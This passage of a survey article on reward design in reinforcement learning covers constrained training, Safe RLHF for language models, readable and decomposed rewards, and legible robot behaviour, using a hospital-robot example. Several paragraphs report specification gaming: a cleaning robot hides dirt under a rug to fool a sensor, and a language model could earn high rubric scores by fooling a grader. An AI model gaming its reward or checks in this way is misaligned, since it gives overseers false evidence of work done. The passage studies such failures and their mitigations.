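Their last argument is that constraints improve accountability. An inspector can check whether an agent meets a limit of "at most 0.10 collisions a day", and anyone who raises the limit to 0.15 has visibly relaxed the requirement. A penalty of 70 per collision sets no such limit. Lowering it to 65 looks like routine tuning, yet in the hospital example it changes the best policy from cautious to rushed and quadruples the number of collisions.

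Ramirez and colleagues list five objections to their position. They accept that a penalty is often the better description when the designer wants less of something but has no threshold in mind. Two other objections are practical. One is that fixed penalties fit existing training software, and they answer that the Lagrangian method can use most of the same software. The other is that moderate tuning often gives adequate results, and they answer that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement.

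The remaining objections are harder to dismiss. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, especially when the agent estimates its costs from small samples, and damping adds more settings to tune. The team replies that a fixed penalty faces the same noise and makes choosing the penalty the hard part. This is fair, but a fixed penalty at least gives the agent an objective that doesn't change during training. As with penalties, a policy that is safe enough in training may also break its limit on new data, so a hospital that chooses a constraint must still count collisions in the real building.

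### Specifying behaviour by its frequency

Constraints can also make a designer's job easier when safety is not the main concern. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained video game characters. An agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time.

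Roy and colleagues first tried penalties, with seven possible weights for each requirement. With only the marker requirement, many of the seven runs succeeded. With the lava requirement added, two of the 49 runs gave a good policy that met both requirements. With all three requirements, none of the 343 runs succeeded. They admit that an expert would search more cleverly, but each new requirement still multiplies the number of combinations by seven.

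Their alternative sets the cost to 1 on every step where a given behaviour occurs and to 0 otherwise. The average cost is the share of steps with that behaviour, so the designer can directly set a limit such as "in lava at most 1% of the time". Each requirement has its own multiplier.

When the team set an impossible requirement, never touching the ground, its multiplier grew until learning collapsed. The team fixed this by scaling the multipliers and the weight on the task reward to always add up to 1. But with five requirements at once, the constraints could take nearly all the weight, and the agent learned to satisfy them without ever reaching its goal. Adding a sixth constraint, to reach the goal in 99% of episodes, fixed this. Training went faster still when this constraint's multiplier could also raise the weight on the task reward. The method then met four requirements in a much larger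 game world, although training took up to 50 million steps.

Once success is itself a constraint, the reward may be unnecessary. Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, trained a six-legged Sony robot to stand up using a task reward of zero. The constraints required it to:

- finish with each leg joint within 0.001 radians or metres of its target
- avoid falling over or touching the floor with its body
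- keep its hip joints below 2 radians per second
- finish with its body level.

The multipliers replaced hand-tuned weights. The multiplier for keeping the body level rose early in training and fell once the robot had learned to level itself, which left more weight for the harder constraints.

Five hand-designed rewards failed to bring the robot upright in simulation, while a version with only the joint and falling constraints succeeded. Ishihara and colleagues do not rule out that another reward could work. With all the constraints, the real robot stood up from all 19 starting poses without further training, and nine of those poses were harder than the ones in the simulated test. Even with the constraints, the simulated robot's body touched the floor 0.6% of the time. The method also needs a task with a clear standard of success, so a goal with no natural limit, such as "walk as fast as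 possible", still needs a reward.

### Rare disasters within an average limit

A limit of 25 on the average cost per shift still allows a robot to have a cost of 0 on 99 shifts and 2,500 on the hundredth. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that the best policy under such a limit may combine rare catastrophes with behaviour that is too cautious the rest of the time. Their method constrains only the excess:

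E[max(C − b, 0)] ≤ 0

C is the total cost of an episode and b is the budget. An episode under budget no longer makes up for one over budget, so the robot above has an average excess of 24.75 and fails. The agent's state includes a running total of cost because its actions must depend on how much of the budget is left. The agent trains with many budgets, so the user can choose one after training without having to retrain it.

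In one test, a simulated car had to reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards, with a budget of 25. The table compares two versions of the same agent.

| Constraint on | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess cost | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

The first agent met its limit but still went over 25 in more than a third of episodes. The second earned only 2% less return and went over far less often. It did not meet the constraint exactly, because training allows a small tolerance and relies on imperfect estimates. A version trained for this one budget went over in 0.7% of episodes, with a return of 30.1. Moghimi and Ávila Pires name the lack of theoretical guarantees as a key limitation.

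A hard cap on every episode gives a stronger guarantee, as Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, shows with a toy cleaning robot. A cheap sensor counts cells that look clean, so the robot can score well by covering dirt with a rug. The cost is 1 for each piece of dirt that the robot hides, or picks up and never delivers to the bin. Osei proves that, in every episode:

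dirt that seems to be gone = dirt delivered to the bin + cost

If the system stops the robot before its cost can exceed K, the sensor reading can never exceed the robot's actual work by more than K. A limit on the average cost would allow a much larger error in some episodes. The experiments used a fixed penalty instead of a cap. The trained robot hid nothing, but it delivered only two of the four pieces. The guarantee also holds only if the designer has listed every way to fool the sensor, which is far easier in a grid of 25 cells than in a hospital.

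Other work aims to make training itself safer. A multiplier rises only after violations, so agents tend to swing between breaking the limit and being too cautious. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds an extra penalty that applies only during a violation and grows with its size. The penalty is weaker where a small change in the policy would greatly change the cost, to avoid overshooting. Among twelve methods compared on nine simulated tasks, the paper's method had the best return within the limit on all four navigation tasks, but several older methods did better on one of the running tasks. The limit is still on average cost, so steadier training can still produce a policy that allows rare disasters.

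### Limits on harm in language models

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. That single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict.

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, separates the two. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it, one set of human judgements trains a reward model r for helpfulness, and another trains a cost model c for harm. The language model then has to solve:

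maximise E[r] − β · KL subject to E[c] ≤ τ

The KL term measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, β sets the weight of that term, and τ is the limit on harm. The multiplier works as it does for robots. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same objective to test a new algorithm on a very small language model, and gives more weight to harm whenever the expected cost is over the limit.

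Safe RLHF also limits only the average cost, so low-cost answers can offset high-cost ones. Its costs can be negative, so nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 together meet a limit of 0. Two successors replace the average limit. HC-RLHF (2025) requires high confidence that the model is safe, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. Others change how the model meets the limit. SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with simpler supervised learning, while LARA (2026) keeps the trained model unchanged and adjusts the balance between reward and cost as the model writes each answer.

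Cycling matters here too, because a company deploys the final model, not an average of the models from training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses "optimistic" updates, which are based on a prediction of the next change in both the model and the multipliers, so that the final model converges.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) compares its method with Safe RLHF by how often each trained model's answers beat the starting model's. The new method won 82.1% of comparisons on harmlessness, against 76.5% for Safe RLHF, and 80.7% on helpfulness, against 79.4%. A model trained without a cost model still won 60.7% on harmlessness, because helpful answers also tend to be harmless. A constraint therefore has less to correct here than in a robot task where speed causes collisions.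 But a win rate counts a slightly safer answer the same as a much safer one, so these figures reveal little about the worst answers.

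## Can the reward itself be made readable?

A constraint's limit is explicit, but someone has to read the rest of the hospital robot's reward to check whether it matches the rule the hospital intended. Devidze's reasons for making rewards readable include debugging, protection against tampering, and teaching. In educational games and training simulators, human learners earn points and must be able to see what the points are for.

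A readable reward can slow learning, however. In one of Devidze's tests, an agent had to cross a grid of 49 cells, divided into four rooms, and leave through an exit in the far corner. It earned 10 for leaving and 0 for everything else. That reward is easy to read, but an agent using Q-learning needed 20,570 practice runs to reach 95% of the full return, because it had nothing to learn from until it happened to find the exit.

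### Faster learning from unreadable numbers

Designers can speed up learning by adding rewards for progress, but careless additions change what the agent should do. The earlier bonus of 5 per wash, for example, let the hospital robot wash all day. Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, avoids this problem. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. The reward for a step then becomes:

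R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gets a bonus for moving to a more promising state and loses it for moving back. Suppose the hospital robot's potential is 5 when it is clean and 0 when it is contaminated. Without discounting, the robot gets an extra 5 for washing off contamination, nothing extra for a second wash, and loses the 5 when it visits isolation, so no loop of visits and washes produces a net bonus.

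Over a whole run, the additions cancel almost completely:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, as long as the potential is zero when the run ends. The total shaping reward then depends only on the starting state, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount.

The most helpful potential is the best return the agent can get from each state. The right action then immediately earns more than any wrong one, so the agent doesn't need to look ahead. In the four rooms, this cut practice runs from 20,570 to 15.

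The drawback is that all 49 cells now have rewards, and the numbers no longer correspond to the designer's rules. Without discounting, a clean hospital robot k steps from the ward has a best return of 10 − k. A step towards the ward therefore earns −1 + (11 − k) − (10 − k) = 0, and a step away earns −2. A contaminated robot at the ward door has a best return of 5, and going straight in earns 4, so the shaped reward for entering while contaminated is 4 − 5 = −1.

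An inspector who looks for the hygiene penalty of 5 will find −1 instead, which seems milder than the −2 for a step in the wrong direction. Both numbers are correct, because each is the return the robot loses by taking that action, and under this reward it loses less by a contaminated entry than by a step in the wrong direction. But nobody could work out the hygiene rule from these numbers.

### Rewarding only a few states

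Devidze's method, explicable reward design (EXPRD), looks for a compromise between the two extremes. It assumes a teacher who already knows the best policy and wants to write a better reward for a learner. The teacher solves an optimisation problem:

- **Maximise** the informativeness of the new reward.
- **Keep the best policy:** any policy that is best under the new reward must also be best under the original one.
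- **Limit the number of rewarded states:** apart from the goal, at most B states may have non-zero rewards.
- **Limit the size** of every reward.

The second condition is slightly weaker than the guarantee from shaping. If several policies tie for best, the new reward may favour some of them over others, but it can't make a worse policy optimal.

Informativeness measures how well a short-sighted agent could do. For an agent that looks only h steps ahead, EXPRD calculates how much better the right action seems than a wrong one, and compares this with the true gap:

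informativeness = − Σ max(0, true gap − gap over h steps)

The sum covers all states, all wrong actions and several values of h (1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 in the experiments). With the original reward and a small h, right and wrong steps look the same far from the exit, so the score is low. The highest possible score is 0, and potential-based shaping with the ideal potential reaches it.

Standard methods quickly find the best rewards for any one choice of five cells, but there are about 1.7 million ways to choose five from the 48 that are not the goal. EXPRD therefore adds one cell at a time, always the one that raises the score most. Devidze proved that, under some technical conditions, this shortcut achieves a guaranteed fraction of the best possible improvement.

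The table gives results for the four rooms, averaged over 40 repetitions.

| Reward | States with rewards | Runs to reach 75% of full return | Runs to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| Hand-made bonuses | 6 | Never | Never |
| EXPRD, designer picks five states | 6 | 773 | 14,252 |
| EXPRD picks three states | 4 | 474 | 1,514 |
| EXPRD picks five states | 6 | 280 | 822 |
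| EXPRD without a limit | 49 | 48 | 90 |
| Ideal shaping | 49 | 5 | 15 |

Rewards in just five more states made learning 25 times faster, although ideal shaping was still about 55 times faster than that.

The hand-made bonuses gave 1 for the right action and −1 for any other in five states that looked important, including the doorways between rooms. With these bonuses, an agent can earn more by stepping back and forth through a doorway forever than by leaving through the exit. Stepping back and forth earns 1 every second step, which is worth about 10.3 at the discount factor of 0.95. From a doorway five steps from the exit, taking the bonus once and then leaving is worth only about 8.7. EXPRD removed the flaws in the hand-made bonuses while using the same states, but the agent learned much faster when EXPRD chose the states itself.

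In a second test, the agent moved along a corridor and had to pick up a key near one end before it could use the exit at the other. EXPRD divided the corridor into 20 segments and counted each as two states, depending on whether the agent had the key. It could reward five of these 40 states besides the goal. The agent failed to learn from the original reward but learned well from EXPRD's, which included a large reward for picking up the key. An agent that used a neural network also learned faster with EXPRD's reward, though EXPRD's guarantee about the best policy may not hold for such agents.

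EXPRD preserves the original reward's mistakes along with its merits. If the hospital's reward had no hygiene penalty, the new reward would be shorter and more helpful, but the robot would still skip washing. The method also needs a teacher who has already solved the task, which is reasonable in a classroom or a simulator but less so for an unsolved problem.

### Rewards that follow the learner

The most useful reward also depends on what the learner already does well. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, let the teacher watch the learner and rewrite the reward during training. Their simplest score for a new reward is:

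score = Σ D(s) · T(s) · P(a)² · [A(a) − Ā] · [R(a) − R̄]

D(s) is how often the learner visits state s, T(s) is how often the teacher's policy visits it, and P(a) is the probability that the learner takes action a there. A(a) measures how good the action really is, R(a) is its new reward, and Ā and R̄ are the averages of A and R over the learner's current choices. The score is high when the new reward favours better actions in states that the learner visits and ought to visit.

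Suppose a state has a right action and a wrong one that loses 2, and the teacher considers giving them rewards of 1 and −1. If the learner chooses at random, the state contributes 0.5 to the score, before weighting by visits. If the learner chooses correctly 90% of the time, the state contributes about 0.06, so the teacher does better by putting the reward elsewhere.

The team tested the method on versions of the same two tasks. To keep the rewards readable, the method had to give the same rewards to every cell in a block of the grid, and in the corridor its rewards had to follow a small decision tree. Agents learned faster with these rewards than with EXPRD's fixed ones, and the advantage was larger when the agents began with different bad habits, such as taking wrong actions at doorways.

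But a reward that keeps changing is harder to inspect, however simple each version is. The main experiments allowed a new reward every five runs, or up to 40,000 versions over the 200,000 runs of the longest example. Devidze reports that updating the reward only every 100 or 1,000 runs did not harm overall performance. With updates every 1,000 runs, an inspector would have 200 versions to read.

### Is a short reward a readable one?

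Devidze describes the number of rewarded states as a proxy for readability, but it is a poor one for the hospital robot. The robot loses 1 on every step, so every state has a non-zero reward and the count is as high as it can be, even though the rule "lose 1 per step" is short and easy to understand.

A reward can also do well on this proxy and still be hard to read. EXPRD limits how many states have rewards, but each of those states can have a different reward for each action. Six states with four actions allow up to 24 numbers, and the method chooses them to help the agent learn, not to match reasons a person would give. A reader might see that a doorway matters without knowing why one action there has twice the reward of another.

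The EXPRD experiments measured learning speed and counted rewarded states, but no one asked people to read the rewards. The results show that an agent can learn well from a short reward, not that people understand such a reward better. To test that directly, researchers could plant an error in several versions of a reward and measure how often, and how quickly, engineers find it.

### Trees learned from people's preferences

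Sometimes nobody can write the reward down, but people can tell which of two attempts is better. An algorithm can learn a reward from such comparisons, but it usually stores the reward in a neural network that no one can read. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) uses a decision tree instead. Each branch tests a condition, such as whether the distance to the goal is below 1.16, and each end point, or leaf, gives a reward for the step.

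The method first turns the comparisons into a score for each attempt. It then spreads that score evenly over the attempt's steps and sets each leaf's reward to the average for the steps that fall in it. To grow the tree, it adds the question that best separates high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. Finally, it prunes the tree, using a penalty for each leaf to favor smaller trees.

Spreading a trip's score evenly across its steps can credit the wrong steps. Suppose a hospital robot takes eight steps in the corridor and two in the ward on a good trip, which scores 10, and all ten steps in the corridor on a bad trip, which scores 0. With one trip of each kind, the method gives each ward step a reward of 1 and each corridor step 0.44. If nine trips in ten are good, the reward for each corridor step rises to 0.88, although the robot achieves nothing by being there.

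Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four simulated tasks, using about 600 comparisons per task, which take a person roughly an hour. When a program made the comparisons using the true reward, agents did as well as those trained directly on that reward on two tasks and slightly worse on the other two. When 62 people made the comparisons, agents learned to land a spacecraft and balance a pole, but failed to learn a maze and a driving task as intended.

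Reading the tree revealed what had gone wrong with the driving task. The first two questions sensibly gave the highest reward close to the goal and a smaller one further out. But other branches penalised the car for leaving a narrow band around its starting line and rewarded it for facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, and in most of the successful attempts that people saw, it drove straight ahead, so the method learned to reward driving straight as if it were part of the task.

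The tree also breaks down an agent's total reward by leaf. Late in training, two runs ranked in the top 10% by the learned reward. In one, the car drove to the goal, while in the other it drove straight ahead although the goal was behind it. The breakdown showed this difference clearly, but the total did not show it at all.

This is better evidence for readability than a count of rewarded states, because people read the reward and found a real error. However, those people were the method's inventors. The 62 participants compared attempts and did not try to interpret trees. The largest trees would also be harder for anyone to follow.

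Some developers of language models write the reward as a rubric. An expert lists what a good answer should contain and gives each item a weight. Another model checks which items the answer satisfies, and the reward is their share of the total weight. For a question about a child's fever, a rubric might give 5 points for listing the signs that call for a doctor, 3 for a correct dose and 2 for plain wording. An answer that gets only the dose wrong earns 7 of the 10 points, for a reward of 0.7.

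A doctor can read and correct this list without knowing machine learning. The grading is harder to inspect because a model judges whether the wording is plain, and the rubric doesn't show how it makes that judgment. If the grader is easy to fool, the language model can learn to earn high scores without giving better answers, just as the robot with the faulty basin sensor learned to roll past the basin without washing.

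### Keeping the parts of a reward separate

The hospital's reward is already readable, but its parts disappear when the robot adds them up. At the ward door, the robot compares 4 for entering with 5 for washing, and neither number mentions hygiene. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep named parts separate throughout training. The agent learns one value for each part and still chooses the action with the highest total:

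Q(s, a) = Q_time(s, a) + Q_delivery(s, a) + Q_hygiene(s, a)

For a contaminated robot at the ward door, without discounting, the values are:

| Part | Enter now | Wash first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −1 | −5 | −4 |
| Delivery | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Hygiene | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | +1 |

The last column shows why the robot takes the detour. It makes the delivery on either route, but the detour adds four steps and avoids a penalty of 5. A nurse can understand this, and an engineer can see that the decision is close, because a detour of five extra steps would make the two options equal.

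Such a table becomes tiring to read when there are many parts, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a shorter version. It lists the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages, then the fewest disadvantages that make each of those advantages necessary. Suppose an action has advantages of 6, 3 and 1, and disadvantages of 7, 0.5 and 0.5. The disadvantages total 8, so the shorter version lists the advantages of 6 and 3. It also lists the disadvantage of 7, which is enough to show that the advantage of 6 would not be enough alone. This reduces the explanation from six reasons to three.

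These explanations are only as accurate as the values behind them. An earlier method, HRA, trained each part as if the agent would go on to do whatever scored best on that part. In the hospital, HRA would calculate the time value of turning towards the basin as if the robot then turned straight back and entered the ward unwashed, taking three steps in total. It would calculate the hygiene value as if the robot went on to wash. The robot can't do both, and its screen would show that washing adds two steps when it really adds four.

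Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every part using the same next action, the one with the highest total:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a)]

Here c is the part and a⁺ is the shared next action. They proved that, when the agent stores its values in a table, each part converges to its true value under the best policy. In a small grid with treasure, gold and cliffs, the neural-network version of their method learned nearly exact values. The HRA agent stopped directly below the treasure and pushed against a wall until time ran out. Its separate values showed that it was predicting reward from the treasure and, later, from the gold, even though taking the treasure would have ended the run.

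Splitting the reward into parts also eases the conflict between readability and learning speed. A designer can add potential-based shaping as a separate part. Its additions sum to −Φ(s) from state s onwards, whatever the agent does, so once training has converged, the shaping part has the same value for every action. Its entry in the difference column is therefore zero, and the explanation contains only the parts the designer wrote for people.

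Engineers have used decomposition mainly to find faults. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios* (Iucci, 2021) applied it to a warehouse robot that constantly slowed down to stay safe. The revised robot used its range of actions more evenly, and the explanations revealed remaining weaknesses in its policy. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the approach to actor-critic algorithms, a widely used family that trains a policy and its value estimates together.

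Researchers have also tested decomposition on people without technical training. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* describes an experiment in which 124 people tried to work out how an agent played a simple strategy game. Some saw bars showing the parts of the reward, some saw maps of what the agent was attending to, some saw both, and some saw neither. Only the people who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither.

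*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports two later studies that paired the bars with clips of the agent in important situations. The bars helped people identify an agent's priorities, and adding the clips helped most when the agents' priorities were similar. Saulières lists several other works that combine reward decomposition with a second kind of explanation.

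The bars don't show timing, so a nurse can't tell from the robot's −4 for time when the supplies will arrive. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) presents a method that predicts what will happen at each future step after a given action. For the hospital robot, such a forecast could show a wash within a few steps and a delivery soon after.

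A readable reward does not guarantee an understandable policy. The hospital robot gets −1 per step, 10 for a delivery and −5 for contaminated entry. Suppose it may also refuse a job for a return of 0, and the ward is eight steps away. A clean robot accepts, because the delivery would return 2. A contaminated robot refuses, because it would get −2 if it washed first and −3 if it didn't. A nurse who knows the whole reward could still be baffled when the robot takes supplies to that ward in the morning and refuses in the afternoon. Decomposition can explain the refusal afterwards, as 10 for the delivery against 12 steps of travel, but to predict it she would have to do the robot's calculation herself.

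## Can a reward make the agent's behaviour easier to understand?

A readable reward may not make the robot's behaviour understandable, so a designer might also reward behaviour that a nurse finds easy to follow. This is harder than rewarding deliveries, because what she finds easy to follow depends on her beliefs. The robot's position and its record of washes do not include those beliefs, so a memoryless reward cannot take them into account.

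### Rewards that depend on beliefs

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* defines each kind of understandable behaviour by a score that depends on the behaviour and on the human's beliefs about the robot. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) turns such scores into rewards. It extends a 2021 framework by Miura and Zilberstein in which the agent models how an observer reasons. For each goal the observer thinks possible, the agent calculates how good each action would be and assumes that she considers better actions more likely. It also assumes that she uses Bayes' rule to update her belief after every action, giving more probability to the goals that made the action likely.

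The agent's reward can then be any of the following:

- for legible behaviour, minus the distance between the observer's belief and certainty about the true goal
- for explicable behaviour, minus the probability she gives to the robot acting at random
- for predictable behaviour, minus the probability that her best guess about the next action or state is wrong.

Once the nurse's belief is part of the state, the reward is memoryless again. But a belief can take any value between 0 and 1, so the hospital's 40 combinations of position and cleanliness become infinitely many states. Lepers and colleagues also allow for an observer who sees only part of what happens. A robot that could reach the basin by two corridors might then choose the one with a window, so the nurse can see where it is going.

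People's expectations also shift as they watch. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that behaviour that looks odd can make sense after a few more actions, and behaviour that makes sense can come to look odd. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) therefore compares a robot's plan with expectations that change after each action. Training shifts expectations too, because the robot itself improves. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people watched robots learn two tasks. They at first rated one robot as the faster learner and later the other, which matched the rewards the robots were earning.

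### Three routes to the basin

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines legibility and predictability as inferences in opposite directions. Motion is legible if an observer can infer the goal from it, so that P(goal | motion) is high. Motion is predictable if an observer who knows the goal would expect it, so that P(motion | goal) is high. The paper's experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

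Dragan and colleagues use "predictable" to mean something closer to what Chakraborti and colleagues call "explicable". Under the Chakraborti definitions given earlier, explicability, predictability and legibility can each favour a different route. Suppose a contaminated robot is going from isolation to the basin, and the hospital has three routes between them.

| Route | Steps | Layout | Property |
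|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 4 | Open floor with several equally short ways across; the first two steps also lead to the ward | Explicable |
| Main corridor | 5 | A single track, which also leads towards the ward at first | Predictable |
| Back passage | 5 | Leads away from the ward at once, then splits round a storeroom | Legible |

A nurse who knows that the robot is going to wash expects it to take the shortest route, through the lobby, but cannot predict which way it will cross. Once the robot is in the main corridor, she can predict every remaining step, though she may wonder why it took the longer route.

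A ward nurse may not know whether the robot is going to wash. Dragan and colleagues' model of her reasoning weights each goal by exp(−d), where d is the number of steps the robot's route has added to the shortest trip to that goal. Two steps into the lobby, the robot is still on a shortest route to both the basin and the ward, so she gives each goal 50%. Two steps into the back passage, it has added one step to a trip to the basin. To reach the ward it would have to turn back, which adds four. The odds are therefore e³ to 1, or about 95% for the basin. The extra step lets her judge early whether a contaminated robot is on its way.

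### Rewarding early clues

In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) had a robot maximise legibility directly by bending its path away from what an observer would expect. They capped how far the motion could stray from the expected path, because the bends can otherwise become extreme. In studies with novice users, legibility rose within the cap, but motion beyond it confused people and made them less confident that they knew the robot's goal. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) tested predictable and legible motion on a physical task that people and a robot did together. They did the task better and more fluently, and the people reported more trust and comfort.

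These methods plan a motion for a known goal. To train an agent in the same way, *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) uses a reward equal to the probability of the true goal given the current state and action. If the robot would take an action 60% of the time when heading for the basin and 10% of the time when heading for the ward, the reward is 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. The calculation ignores everything the observer saw earlier. This makes the reward memoryless, but it assumes that she forgets each step as soon as it is over.

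Faria and colleagues tested the reward with pairs of simulated agents that had to collect six food items in a set order. Neither agent could lift an item alone, and only the leader knew the order, so the follower had to work it out from the leader's movements. Over about 250 runs on each of seven grid sizes, from 5 × 5 to 20 × 20, teams with a legible leader took about as many steps as teams with an ordinary leader, or fewer. A detour by the leader can save the team time if it stops the follower from heading for the wrong item. But the followers were programs that inferred goals by Bayes' rule, so the result shows little about how well a person, such as a nurse, would understand the leader.

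Such a reward can also be too large. If the designer doubles it and adds it to the hospital's −1 per step, each clear step earns a net 0.72, so the robot gains by taking a longer route with more clear steps. Lepers and colleagues' rewards don't create this incentive because they are never above zero.

Another shortcut is to assume that the observer thinks like the agent. *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022) models her using the agent's value estimates, so she doesn't need a separate model. In its grid world, with three possible goals in the corners, ordinary agents walked to a wall next to their goal and followed it. The legible agents chose a wall that led to only one goal, and for one of the goals they walked up the middle to keep away from the other two.

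People may be worse at inferring an agent's intentions from its actions than the models predict. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) reports that participants often found this hard. Its method adds a bonus to the task reward when a separate model of human beliefs infers the right goal.

### Learning what people expect

Explicability instead requires knowing what people expect of a robot whose goal they already know. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) measures it by the distance between the robot's behaviour and the closest behaviour people would expect. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) learned to predict people's ratings from such distances. In user studies with a simulated car and a delivery robot, people rated the resulting plans as more explicable than the optimal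 ones.

Gong and Zhang, in *Explicable Policy Search* (2022), brought the idea to reinforcement learning. Their method, EPS, compares two probability distributions over whole runs. One describes what the agent actually does, and the other what the observer expects, given her beliefs about how the world works and what the agent should value. The agent maximises:

expected return − λ · KL(actual runs ‖ expected runs)

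KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and λ sets the weight given to staying close to her expectations.

Learning all of the observer's beliefs would take an impractical amount of questioning. Gong and Zhang proved that a single function u(s, a) contains everything the method needs. To learn it, they show people pairs of short clips and ask which one is more expected, not which one is better. They then fit u so that

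P(clip 1 is more expected) = exp(U₁) / [exp(U₁) + exp(U₂)]

where U₁ and U₂ are the sums of u over the two clips. The agent trains on the task reward plus λ times u, with two further bonuses for randomness. One is for randomness in its own choices, a common aid to exploration. The other is for places where the outcomes of actions are random, because there the agent's choices make less difference to how closely its runs match the expected ones. For a hospital this second bonus is awkward, since it makes a slippery floor slightly more attractive.

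Gong and Zhang first tested EPS on four simulated navigation tasks with programmed observers that held false beliefs. In two tasks, the observer believed the agent was likely to fall into a pit if it went near, so the EPS agent took a detour that an ordinary agent did not. In the other two, the observer believed the agent would slip on ice but handle sand well. The EPS agent took the sandy route when sand only slowed it down, but crossed the ice, against the observer's expectations, when sand could trap it.

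EPS earned 1% to 2% less task reward than the ordinary agent in three tasks and slightly more in the fourth. An agent that learned only from the observer's expectations did much worse, with an average return of −51 on the task where sand was a trap. Gong and Zhang report the highest explicability score for EPS on every task, but these scores are hard to interpret because they follow the returns closely. On the sand-trap task, for example, a method that failed badly had a return of −179 and an explicability score of −181.

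In a second test with human participants, a simulated car had to react when the car in front braked suddenly on a sleety day. Of the 14 valid participants who helped to train the agents, 12 expected braking to work well, although the road was slippery. The ordinary agent swerved at once. The agent that learned only from expectations braked in its lane and came dangerously close to the car in front. The EPS agent braked first and then changed lane.

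Eleven new participants gave EPS an average rating of 7.6 out of 10, against 5.9 for the braking agent and 5.0 for the swerving one. The difference among the three was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the test treated the 33 ratings as if they came from 33 people. A further limitation is that the ratings measure approval, and nobody asked the participants to predict the car's next move.

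A fixed u would soon be out of date for an observer who learns from what she sees. Gong and Zhang assume that her false beliefs persist, which they consider reasonable for deep-seated biases but not for simple gaps in her information. People also differ in what they expect, and Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that a model learned from a crowd will suit an individual, especially when the task is more complicated than moving from place to place.

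### When people expect the unsafe action

A demand for explicable behaviour can conflict with safety in the hospital, as it does on the slippery road. Suppose the nurse at the ward door did not see the robot visit isolation, and thinks it 95% likely that a robot with a delivery will come straight in. The EPS term favours entering by λ(log 0.95 − log 0.05), or about 2.9λ, on that step alone. Washing first is worth 1 more than contaminated entry (5 against 4), so any λ above about 0.34 makes the robot enter the ward contaminated.

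A weighted sum puts no ceiling on what the robot will give up to meet expectations. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2023), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, replace the sum with a limit:

maximise the return in the observer's model, subject to true return ≥ δ × best possible true return

The observer's model contains her beliefs about rewards and about what actions do. Hanni and colleagues assume that she expects the robot to do whatever would get the most reward in that model. The robot may give up some of its own return to meet her expectations, but from every state it must still achieve at least a fraction δ of its best return. The designer chooses δ, which is above 0 and at most 1. With δ = 0.95, the robot may give up at most 5%.

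The policy that suits the observer best may depend on the starting point, so the problem can have several answers that no other permitted policy beats. The exact method finds them all. It first discards every action that would break the limit even if the robot acted perfectly afterwards, then starts from the truly best policy and changes one action at a time. A faster, greedy method starts from the same policy but accepts only changes that stay within the limit and bring it closer to the observer's expectations, and it finds a single answer.

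A cliff-side grid with 16 ordinary cells and four actions has about 4.3 billion policies. With δ = 0.9, the exact method examined about 149,000 of them in 90 minutes and found three answers. The greedy method examined 19 and found one answer in about a second. For larger problems, the designer has to group similar cells and give each group the same action.

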